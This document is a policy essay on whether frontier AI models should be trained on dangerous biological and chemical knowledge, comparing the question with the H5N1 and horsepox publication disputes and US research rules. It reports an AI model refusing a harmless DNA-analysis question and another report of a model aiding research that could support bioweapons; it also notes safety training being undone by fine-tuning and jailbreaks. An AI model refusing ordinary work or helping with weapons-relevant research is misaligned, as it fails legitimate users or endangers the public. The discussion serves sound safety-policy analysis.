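# Should frontier models be trained on the dangerous technical knowledge they are meant to detect?

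## The question and the terms it uses

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, much of it from the internet. Some of that text covers pathogens, toxic chemicals and hacking. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, want those models to recognise and refuse requests for help with weapons. They also want software that scans conversations for such requests. Both jobs seem to require training on the dangerous material, but a model that has learned the material well enough to recognise it may also have learned it well enough to help. Developers and researchers therefore disagree about whether to include it in the training data.

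A moderation system is the software that decides which messages to an AI service go through. It may have to pass a vaccine researcher's question about how a certain virus enters human cells and block nearly the same question from someone who hopes to build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of AI developers, gives a similar example, in which training data on pathogens lets a model assist with vaccines but could also let it assist someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous.

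Existing systems sometimes mistakenly refuse harmless questions and sometimes help with potentially dangerous research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus refused to explain what a "k-mer" is (a basic term in DNA analysis for a stretch of a fixed number of letters), but in the same week talked freely about the genomes of disease-causing viruses. This is one user's experience and gives no error rate. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, in five cases, scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). A rule of trusting scientists would not have helped in those cases.

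### Training, weights and classifiers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most of a model's core knowledge forms at this stage, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers find it hard to remove later. This difficulty has led to interest in data filtering, which means removing chosen material before training begins.

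Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to teach the assistant to refuse certain requests. A model that refuses may still have the information. The Frontier Model Forum states that current safety training changes surface behaviour but not the underlying capabilities, and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes reverse it.

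A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not normally show. People can draw it out by fine-tuning the model again or by using a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that likened fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

How much this matters depends on who holds the weights. A closed model stays under the control of its developer, who can scan users' messages, ban accounts or withdraw the model. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. Whoever downloads it can switch off any external filter, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Its protection is therefore its tamper resistance, which is how much work it takes someone who has the weights to undo a safeguard.

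The distinction between closed and open-weight models is not entirely firm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. A developer that relies on monitoring its users can therefore expect someone else to release a comparable model without that monitoring within about a year. Attackers could also steal a closed model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed case of this as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

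A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, here harmful and harmless. The quickest way to get one is to instruct an ordinary language model to say whether a text is harmful. Fine-tuning a model for the job takes longer but can reduce the compute needed for each check. Google did this with ShieldGemma and Meta with Llama Guard. A probe uses even less compute. It is a small classifier that takes as input a larger model's internal activity (the intermediate numbers the larger model computes while processing a text) instead of the text. Probes add very little delay, though developers generally have to retrain them for each new model.

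A classifier built from a language model carries over whatever that model learned in pretraining, and a probe can only pick up distinctions that the larger model already makes internally. So a developer who builds a detector still has to decide what to include in the underlying model's pretraining data.

### Knowledge with two uses

Dual-use knowledge is knowledge that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It includes much of microbiology and computer security. Developers usually call the weapons-related part CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

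Dual use research of concern, or DURC, is a narrower category, the US government's term for life-science research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The term applies only to research and its results, whereas a training set also includes textbooks, forum posts and other material from the web.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A correct weapon recipe may be one even if everyone who passes it on means well, but a recipe that does not work is not. Information hazards also constrain people who study AI risk, because a careful test of whether a model can help with a weapon could itself produce something dangerous, or break national law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore test proxy knowledge, which is less dangerous knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. For example, they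 might measure how much a model helps people grow harmless bacteria. Much of the public evidence on this subject comes from proxies, and it is uncertain how well that evidence applies to real weapons.

### Four separate decisions

People who argue about "training on dangerous data" often run four decisions together.

A developer can leave dangerous text in a general model's pretraining data without deciding to, because web-scale collections contain harmful material that stays there until someone removes it. There is little dispute about removing the most dangerous material. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that companies share filters for content such as bioweapon protocols, because "no developer benefits from this content in their corpus". There is less agreement the closer the material is to ordinary virology. The Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use content would severely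 degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question how far filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computers is to defending them.

A developer can go further and add such text on purpose. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) did this with toxic language, a much milder hazard than weapons knowledge. They added toxic Reddit posts to a model's training data but changed the training signal on the toxic passages, so that the model learned to predict the ordinary text that followed an insult without learning to produce the insult. A developer might also add hazardous text as a defense. *DETER* (2026) tests whether material that a filter would have removed can instead make a model harder to fine-tune on that subject.

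Another option is to train a separate detector on the material. The detector returns a verdict or a score, and users of the service cannot ask it for instructions, so its knowledge is harder to misuse than the same knowledge in an assistant. It may not need real weapons documents. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples that it generated from written rules about what is and is not permitted.

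Finally, a developer can keep the material out of the model and supply it only when a vetted user needs it. This is a form of managed access, which means giving data or a capability only to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper of the same name, sketches a version in which the model can consult a database of dual-use knowledge only in conversations with trusted users. The scheme relies on a model's ability to use information in its prompt that was not in its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility, for biology, of training in a way that produces two models, one with the dual-use capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. The Frontier Model Forum describes a looser arrangement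 in which verified medical researchers get a version of the ordinary model with fewer restrictions. This arrangement assumes that the knowledge is already in the model.

A good argument for one of these decisions is often a poor one for another. A vaccine researcher's need for detailed pathogen biology is a reason to give that researcher access to it, but a much weaker reason to build the same detail into a model that anyone can use. Likewise, if a detector needs examples of harmful requests, that is a reason to train the detector on them, but it doesn't determine what the general model should contain.

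### The two arguments in short

The case for keeping the material is that a model cannot judge what it does not understand. Wang and colleagues argue that discarding risky text makes a model worse at recognising and responding to risky inputs once it is in use. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), another study of toxicity, reports that developers could more easily suppress toxic output in models that had been trained on some toxic text. It concludes that the choice of pretraining data is an empirical matter and that nobody should assume removing bad data gives a better model.

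It is reasonable to worry that a moderation filter with no knowledge of virology will flag alarming words and miss a dangerous question phrased in bland language. But the service that refused the k-mer question had a model that could discuss virus genomes at length, so knowledge in the main model is evidently not enough to make moderation good.

The argument against such training is that people can extract what a model has learned, or steal the model itself. EleutherAI gives the example of a bomb: a model that does not know how to make one is of little use to a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses a request. Leaving the knowledge out also avoids relying on refusals, classifiers and account checks to guard it, all of which have to withstand people trying to defeat them. The *Singapore Consensus* records that both human experts and automated attacks consistently get past the safeguards on frontier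 systems.

A model can still acquire the filtered knowledge in other ways. Someone seeking to misuse the model may paste the material into the prompt or fine-tune the model on it. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model might work out something dangerous by combining pieces of information that the filter individually classified as harmless.

These arguments may conflict less than they appear to. The evidence for keeping bad data comes largely from research on toxicity, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it extends to weapons. They distinguish propensities, such as rudeness or a readiness to comply with harmful requests, from precise knowledge, such as a particular scientific fact. A model can be rude without precise knowledge, and exposure to rudeness may help it behave better. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents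 can remove the knowledge. If their hypothesis is right, a model might learn what a request for a weapon looks like without learning how to fulfil it, and the practical problem would be where to draw the line between the two.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions apply to each experiment, product decision and policy, and the answers often pull in different directions.

1. Does recognition need the material? Recognition covers two tasks: telling that a text belongs to a dangerous subject, and telling that a request serves a harmful purpose. Knowledge of the subject should help with identifying the subject. It helps less with purpose. When the vaccine researcher and the weapon maker type the same words, the difference lies in who is asking, and no amount of virology will reveal that.

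2. How much ability does it add? The most direct measure is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with an AI model and without it, for instance with only the internet to help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the results so far mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and tested models that are now out of date; a later one found substantial help on proxy tasks.

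3. Can the decision be undone? A developer who left something out can add it later by fine-tuning or through the prompt. Going the other way is harder. Methods for making a finished model "unlearn" a subject have so far survived only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, by the estimate in the *Singapore Consensus*, and nobody can recall weights once they are public. Filtering has its own version of the problem, though. As Casper and colleagues observe, a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run and then have to train the model again from scratch.

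4. Who gets access? The same training data carries a different risk in a model that only a company's own staff can use, one that checked customers can use, one open to any paying user and one that anybody can download. Access can also widen after the decision, through theft or a later release of the weights.

5. Could a misuser find the material anyway? Often the answer is yes, at least in part, since much weapons-relevant information is already online. The useful comparison is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Small additions can still accumulate over many releases. Material that is public may also be scattered and hard to judge, and a model can help a novice find the relevant parts faster and make sense of them. O'Brien and colleagues give a rough idea of what the sorting alone is worth: the standard collection of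 proxy papers and test questions on biological, chemical and cyber threats cost its makers more than $200,000 to put together. An attacker who obtains a model pretrained on such papers does not have to pay for that work.

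## The bird flu papers and US policy on dual-use research

Biologists argued over a version of this question before large language models existed. In 2011 two laboratories had results that could help health authorities recognise a dangerous flu virus or help someone make one. The US government tried to stop the details from being published, changed its mind four months later, and has rewritten its rules for such research several times since.

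### The dispute of 2011 and 2012

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use to stand in for humans. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had paid for the work. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

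The government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. NIH's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* dates this to the autumn of 2011, after the authors had submitted both papers. The viruses already existed, so the board could only advise on how much of the work to publish.

The board recommended leaving out the methods and other details that would let a reader repeat the experiments. In a statement that January, NIH (2012) explained that people who wished to do harm might replicate the work. Butler and Ledford (2012) reported in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* that the board also feared publication would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses, making an accidental release more likely.

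On 20 December 2011 the government passed the advice on to the two journals as a request. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre that runs a news service on infectious disease, called the request unprecedented in *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011). Officials also started work on a way to give the full details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to a government statement reproduced by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012). This would have been an early form of managed access.

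People who wanted the papers published in full argued mainly that this would help surveillance. Anthony Fauci, who then ran NIH's infectious disease institute, represented the United States at an international meeting on the papers in February 2012. He told the *New York Times*, as quoted by the blog emptywheel, that there was a strong but not unanimous consensus for getting the information to scientists easily. He argued that the details could help them notice when a virus in nature was developing the ability to cause a pandemic. Supporters also expected the results to guide work on vaccines.

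The surveillance argument resembles the one AI developers now make about recognition. Laboratory staff who test samples from poultry markets cannot flag a worrying change in the virus unless they know which changes to worry about. But this only justifies giving the details to those staff, not to everyone else, which is why the government's plan for secure access was a serious alternative to full publication.

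The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012 to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The members voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. In a statement quoted by MDedge, a medical news site, the board said the revised papers still raised dual-use concerns, but the additional information had changed how it weighed the risks and benefits. It no longer thought the data would "immediately enable misuse".

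Some of the new information was about how dangerous the viruses were. Fouchier had told a public meeting in February that his virus spread less easily and caused less disease than early press reports had suggested. His revised paper also had more room to discuss the public health benefits, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. Kawaoka told CIDRAP that explaining such benefits had played a key part in the board's deliberations.

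This makes the reversal a weak precedent for openness in general. Most of the members came to think these particular papers were less dangerous and more useful than they had first appeared, but six members, a third of the total, still voted against publishing Fouchier's. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions. NIH replied by defending the process, pointing to the board's scientific review and its briefing on the latest security information, according to CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies*.

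NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the US health secretary accepted the recommendation on 20 April, The Scientist reported. CIDRAP reported that week that Fouchier planned to publish even if that meant breaking Dutch export rules, but the Dutch government soon granted him a permit. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, in a special issue that was free to read.

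### Whether the benefits arrived

Once the papers were published, any laboratory could compare new H5N1 samples with their results, so the papers could at least help with surveillance. It is much harder to show that a health authority acted sooner, or that a particular vaccine exists, because of them. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reviews the literature on experiments of this kind. It describes the benefits in general terms, such as insight into how viruses evolve and help with developing vaccines, and traces no vaccine or outbreak warning to the H5N1 papers.

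The harms are no easier to trace. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the papers, but deliberate pandemics would be very rare even if the risk were real, so we can't conclude much from fourteen years without a known case. People deciding about such material are usually comparing a diffuse benefit with an unlikely disaster, and this case doesn't show which was larger.

Researchers also disagree about whether safer experiments could have produced the same benefits. Gillum and colleagues cite the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani, who argued that scientists could learn much of what they wanted to know using less hazardous methods. Virologists respond that safer substitutes often fail to capture how a virus infects, persists and affects its host. The same doubt applies to AI research that tests models on proxy knowledge.

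### From advice to a funding ban

US policy on this research began with advice from a committee of the US National Academies, which published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The report, often called the Fink Report after the committee's chairman, recommended that scientists and officials review seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These were defined by their results, such as making a vaccine ineffective or making a pathogen spread more easily. The government set up the NSABB in response, and the board helped turn the idea into the category of dual use research of concern, or DURC.

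The first DURC policy came out on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the bird flu papers, according to the dates in the National Academies' *Official Statements* (2013). It required federal agencies to check the research they were already funding and new proposals for dual-use concerns. The policy covered only projects that involved both one of 15 named agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment. The board drew on the new policy in its recommendations and stressed an urgent need for better ways to communicate such research, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012). A second DURC policy, in 2014, made research institutions responsible for reviewing their own scientists' work.

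Flu researchers had meanwhile stopped their H5N1 experiments voluntarily. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013. The government released further rules the following month. In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. By then people commonly called such work gain-of-function research. The term is loose, since biologists also use it for routine techniques that give an organism a new trait to study a gene.

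The pause ended in December 2017 with a new framework for "potential pandemic pathogens". A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would now review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The bird flu papers had not had this early review, but introducing it did not end the distrust. The panel approved two new H5N1 projects at the laboratories that had started the controversy, and the public learned of this from *Science*. Officials then named the projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. Outsiders knew that the panel had reviewed the projects but could not judge how well it had done so.

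After the COVID-19 pandemic, the board proposed widening the rules to cover pathogens that spread easily but kill few of the people they infect. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times* that the board also discussed computer programs that might work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined and replaced the DURC rules and the 2017 framework. It dropped the short list of pathogens in favour of broad categories and considered threats to crops and livestock as well as people, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024). Work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential would go to a further, department-level review. Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the earlier rules, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. He found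 it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the government would not publish detailed information about risky projects.

The people who would have had to decide whether the policy covered a given experiment were less happy with it. Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in October 2024 with 45 participants, mostly biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists. The participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms unclear, and they expected institutions to interpret the same rule differently. One said that people in their position "literally don't know how to apply this". The participants were invited, so the workshop was not a survey of the profession.

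Hardly anyone got to apply the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in the meantime. NIH ended its support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, under a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

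The suspensions reached further than many scientists expected. In July 2025 the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, objecting that the government had suspended dozens of grants, some for research that scientists had long considered essential to public health (ASM 2025). A later article on a Chinese news site, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were suspended and that about half concerned tuberculosis. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

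### The policy of July 2026

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy approved the replacement on 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) described it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. More exactly, it prohibits federal funding for that research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026) acknowledges that stopping all such work by US organisations would take new legislation.

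The ban covers work on a biological agent if the work aims at any of seven outcomes, produces one, or runs a substantial risk of producing one:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect
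- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

Most of these were already on the 2004 list. The definition also requires that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", for instance for public health, farming or the economy. These consequences can include an information hazard, so the danger need not come from the organism itself. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the potential harm against any contribution to vaccines and treatments. The ban therefore depends on a judgement about risks and benefits, although it looks absolute.

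The policy also bans federal funding for life-science research that involves countries, institutions or individuals "of concern". It sets up a separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, for projects that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund these projects only after a review with several stages.

A scientist who applies for federal money must first judge whether the project meets either definition and confirm the answer in writing. If the project might meet one, the scientist and a review panel at the institution make an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. The panel must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. If the agency is considering the project for funding, the scientist and the panel then write a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it does not produce a banned outcome. A single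 federal board of officials and outside experts reviews these documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation, but the funding agency makes the decision. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the applications in which the scientist declared that the rules did not apply.

These duties continue after the work begins. If a project unexpectedly turns into banned research, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report this may lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

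Under the policy, researchers may use federal money for purely computational work, including developing biological models and software and even designing new forms of biological agents, unless an entity of concern takes part. The funding rules apply once a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent in the laboratory based on such a design.

The White House office will also convene a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov, in *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, described this group as an oversight body that would review how people use and develop the technology. But the policy itself only gives the group the task of monitoring advances, with no stated power to approve or stop anything.

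The rules will not work until agencies issue detailed guidance and set up the review board, and NIH is keeping the projects it flagged in 2025 on hold until both exist. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 180 days in its opening section and 120 days in a later one. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline. The review board was due within 90 days. By early December 2026, the 120-day and 90-day deadlines had passed without a widely reported announcement of the guidance or the board, so the hold may well still be in place.

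### The microbiologists' objections

ASM (2026) responded the day after the release. It supports strong oversight but objects that the policy's definitions are broad, the line between "dangerous" and "potential" research is ambiguous, and the penalties are high. It also argues that the policy would shut down work the country needs for responding to outbreaks. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

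Even some supporters of tighter control were uneasy. Lipsitch told *Science* that officials might apply the policy in ways anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, suggested that the aim was to discourage infectious disease research in general.

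The government had set out its case before these objections appeared. HHS said on 28 July that the policy preserves work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics, and that it is based on the possible consequences of research rather than a limited list of pathogens. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, adds that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research or its publication.

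These assurances answer the charge that the policy forbids vaccine development, but not the complaint about ambiguity, because a scientist still has to guess how a reviewer will interpret "could result in". The policy helps somewhat by counting an outcome as potential only if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Two reasonable experts could still disagree about many experiments. NIH made the tuberculosis suspensions under the executive order, and similar ones might follow under the new policy, which largely keeps the order's wording, as 虎嗅网 points out.

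### What carries over to training data

The clearest lesson is that decisions about dangerous research should come early. By the time the NSABB saw the bird flu papers, the researchers had made the viruses and written up the results, and only poor options remained. Later policies moved the decision to just before an agency funds the work, when the plan is still easy to change. For a language model, the equivalent point is before pretraining. A developer who first asks about weapons-related text when the model is finished is in much the same position as the board was in 2011, with refusals and unlearning methods in place of redaction.

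A board can spend 90 days reviewing one research project, but a training set has billions of documents, too many for people to review one by one. Reviewers can instead examine, in advance, the rule for choosing documents: which subjects the filter covers, how the developer tested it, and how much harmless text it removes. Experience with the 2017 framework suggests that publishing some of the reasoning would also help, since outsiders had little cause to trust a panel that kept its risk reviews secret.

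The choice between lists and judgement is harder. The 2024 policy had already dropped the short list of pathogens, although HHS presents the 2026 policy as a move away from lists. A list is easy to apply and check, but it misses anything nobody thought to include and catches harmless work that involves a listed agent. The 2012 policy reduced this problem because it took into account the kind of experiment as well as the agent. A rule about consequences can cover new dangers, but the people applying it need expertise and may reach different answers.

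Data filters involve the same trade-off. Software can easily search for the names of dangerous pathogens, but it will remove much ordinary medical text and miss dangerous protocols that name none of them. A classifier that estimates how much a document would help a weapon-maker is closer to what developers want. But someone has to define what counts as help, and the biosafety officers' experience suggests that even trained professionals struggle with such definitions. The sensible approach is probably to use a list to find candidate documents and judgement to decide which to remove, with experts checking samples of the removed and retained text.

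Under the 2026 policy, a scientist can lose years of funding for failing to identify a dangerous project but faces no comparable penalty for avoiding a harmless one. Laboratories may well avoid any research that might be considered dangerous. A developer who measures a filter only by how much hazardous text it catches creates the same incentive for excessive caution, which harms users who need ordinary biology.

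Redacting the bird flu papers after the fact failed in 2012 for reasons that also apply to AI. The government could ask the journals to leave details out, but the people who monitor flu viruses needed those details, and officials had only begun to build a secure way to supply them. A developer who filters dangerous material out of a training set but has no way to serve vetted vaccine researchers will face similar pressure to put it back. It would be better to set up managed access for those researchers before filtering.

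### Where the comparison breaks down

These policies govern experiments that the government funds, and it enforces them by threatening to withhold the money. That threat is much weaker against companies that pay for their own training runs. Research institutions that take no federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to follow the 2026 policy, and privately funded laboratory work, such as the Canadian reconstruction of the horsepox virus, can fall outside such rules altogether.

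The bird flu experiments also produced new findings and new viruses that could escape from a laboratory. A training set contains existing text, much of it public, and a copy of a paper cannot infect anyone. So the fear of accidents, an important part of the board's case in 2011, has no direct counterpart in model training. The relevant question for a developer is how much risk the model adds, which reviews of individual experiments were never meant to measure.

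Refusal also has a different effect in each case. If an agency refuses to fund an experiment and nobody else does it, the knowledge is never created, whereas removing a published paper from a training set leaves the paper online and only makes one model less able to help people use it. Removing the paper may still be worth doing, but the benefit is smaller than that of preventing the research, and so is the loss to science.

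Training a language model on virology papers is not research with a biological agent, and in most cases the 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational work. It does not require developers to keep the two H5N1 papers out of a training set.

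## The horsepox paper and the debate over information hazards

In January 2018 the journal *PLOS One* published a paper by scientists who had re-created horsepox, a virus that is probably extinct in nature, from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, and critics feared that the paper would help someone re-create smallpox. The MIT biologist Esvelt notes in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) that nobody disputed that the new virus was physically harmless. The argument was almost entirely about information, which makes it a closer parallel to the debate over training data than the bird flu dispute, which was partly about viruses that might escape from a laboratory.

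Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, before a vaccination campaign eradicated it. The only known samples are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and few people are now vaccinated. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm, more transparency* that anyone able to make the virus from scratch could get around the tight restrictions on those samples.

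### How the paper came to be published

David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta made the virus with money from Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to sell it as a safer smallpox vaccine. US dual-use rules did not cover privately funded work in another country. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the rules probably would not have covered the same experiment in a federally funded American laboratory either, because horsepox was not on their list of agents.

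Noyce and Evans (2018) report in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that they had their university's approval and a legal review, and that four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. They did not ask the World Health Organization (WHO) committee that oversees smallpox research to review the work, although Evans was a member. The committee learned about the finished virus in November 2016, when Evans gave an unscheduled talk at its annual meeting, according to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Evans replied that he had told another WHO group in 2015 that he was discussing such a project with a company.

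A couple of journals rejected the paper, at least one noting biosecurity concerns. *PLOS One* sent it to a committee that screens research for possible misuse. The chairman, Grant McFadden, was a poxvirus researcher who knew Evans well. He and about six colleagues discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks, without consulting outside security experts, and unanimously supported publication. Several scientists wrote to the journal to object. One committee member told NPR that he saw their letters only a few days before publication, though he doubted they would have changed his mind.

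The committee concluded that the paper contained no new information "specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus" and that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. Pandora Report's blog post *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) quotes the committee's statement and then attacks it. Evans wanted to publish so that other researchers could use the techniques for new vaccines and cancer treatments. His coauthor Seth Lederman, Tonix's chief executive, said the company could not communicate with investors and partners without publishing, and that a patent application would make the work public anyway.

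### Whether the benefits needed the paper

The vaccine was the weakest part of this case. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, points out that newer smallpox vaccines avoided the heart problems that Tonix hoped to solve, and that the US government, the only large customer, had said it did not want to fund a new type. DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, reply that stockpiled vaccines expire and that the government may later want better replacements.

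Even if the world needed a horsepox vaccine, developing one did not require a published method, as Inglesby argues. It may not have required a synthetic virus either, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had a natural sample. Evans had known this since 2014, although the paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation". Evans told NPR that he feared some forgotten restriction on the sample would make a vaccine hard to sell. Lederman said he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known about the sample. So the committee approved the paper largely for a benefit that Tonix could have pursued without it.

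The two sides also disagreed about how much the paper would help an attacker. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*. Noyce and Evans add that talented scientists do not need a blueprint, and that the work is still too difficult for people without advanced training and good facilities. Both claims may be true, but they leave out people in between, who have the training but would get stuck. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford and a member of the WHO committee, told NPR that the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". If someone with his background could learn from it, the paper might help some of the people in between.

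### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011), had set out a vocabulary for such disputes seven years earlier. It distinguishes several ways true information can lead to harm, three of which matter here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. A capable group that learns that an atomic bomb can work through fission may be able to figure out the rest, and knowing that someone has succeeded makes the attempt more attractive. An attention hazard comes from pointing at something that people already know or could look up. Someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of options, and a public discussion of the most effective ones shortens the search.

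The horsepox paper raised all three concerns. It provided data by describing its methods, and it showed that horsepox could be synthesized. Esvelt thinks experts already knew this was possible, since other scientists had assembled far larger genomes, but that most people would not have connected those achievements with dangerous viruses until they read news articles about horsepox.

When critics warn about a publication, they also draw attention to it. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) complained in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that "no one seemed to take note". The silence was bad for oversight, but it probably created less of an attention hazard than the outcry over horsepox had.

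Data filtering mainly addresses data hazards. A developer can remove a detailed protocol, but the idea behind it may remain in news reports, policy papers and encyclopaedia articles. A user could still use a model trained on those sources to find out which approaches experts worry about most.

### The case for restraint

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reject the idea of a single scale from openness to secrecy. They recommend that scientists anticipate hazards before starting work, estimate how much the results would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and release the results in the way that most disadvantages malicious people. When the degree of danger is uncertain, they would usually err towards caution, because underestimating a catastrophic risk does more harm than overestimating it.

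Esvelt wants experts from several fields to review some plans confidentially before the experiments begin. Reviewers might have suggested that Evans's group demonstrate its technique on a virus without a deadly relative, or publish the vaccine results without mentioning where the virus came from. He also asks scientists to stop citing dangerous material that is already public, since each citation makes it a little easier to find. He follows his own advice by omitting the references from a paragraph about hazardous information online.

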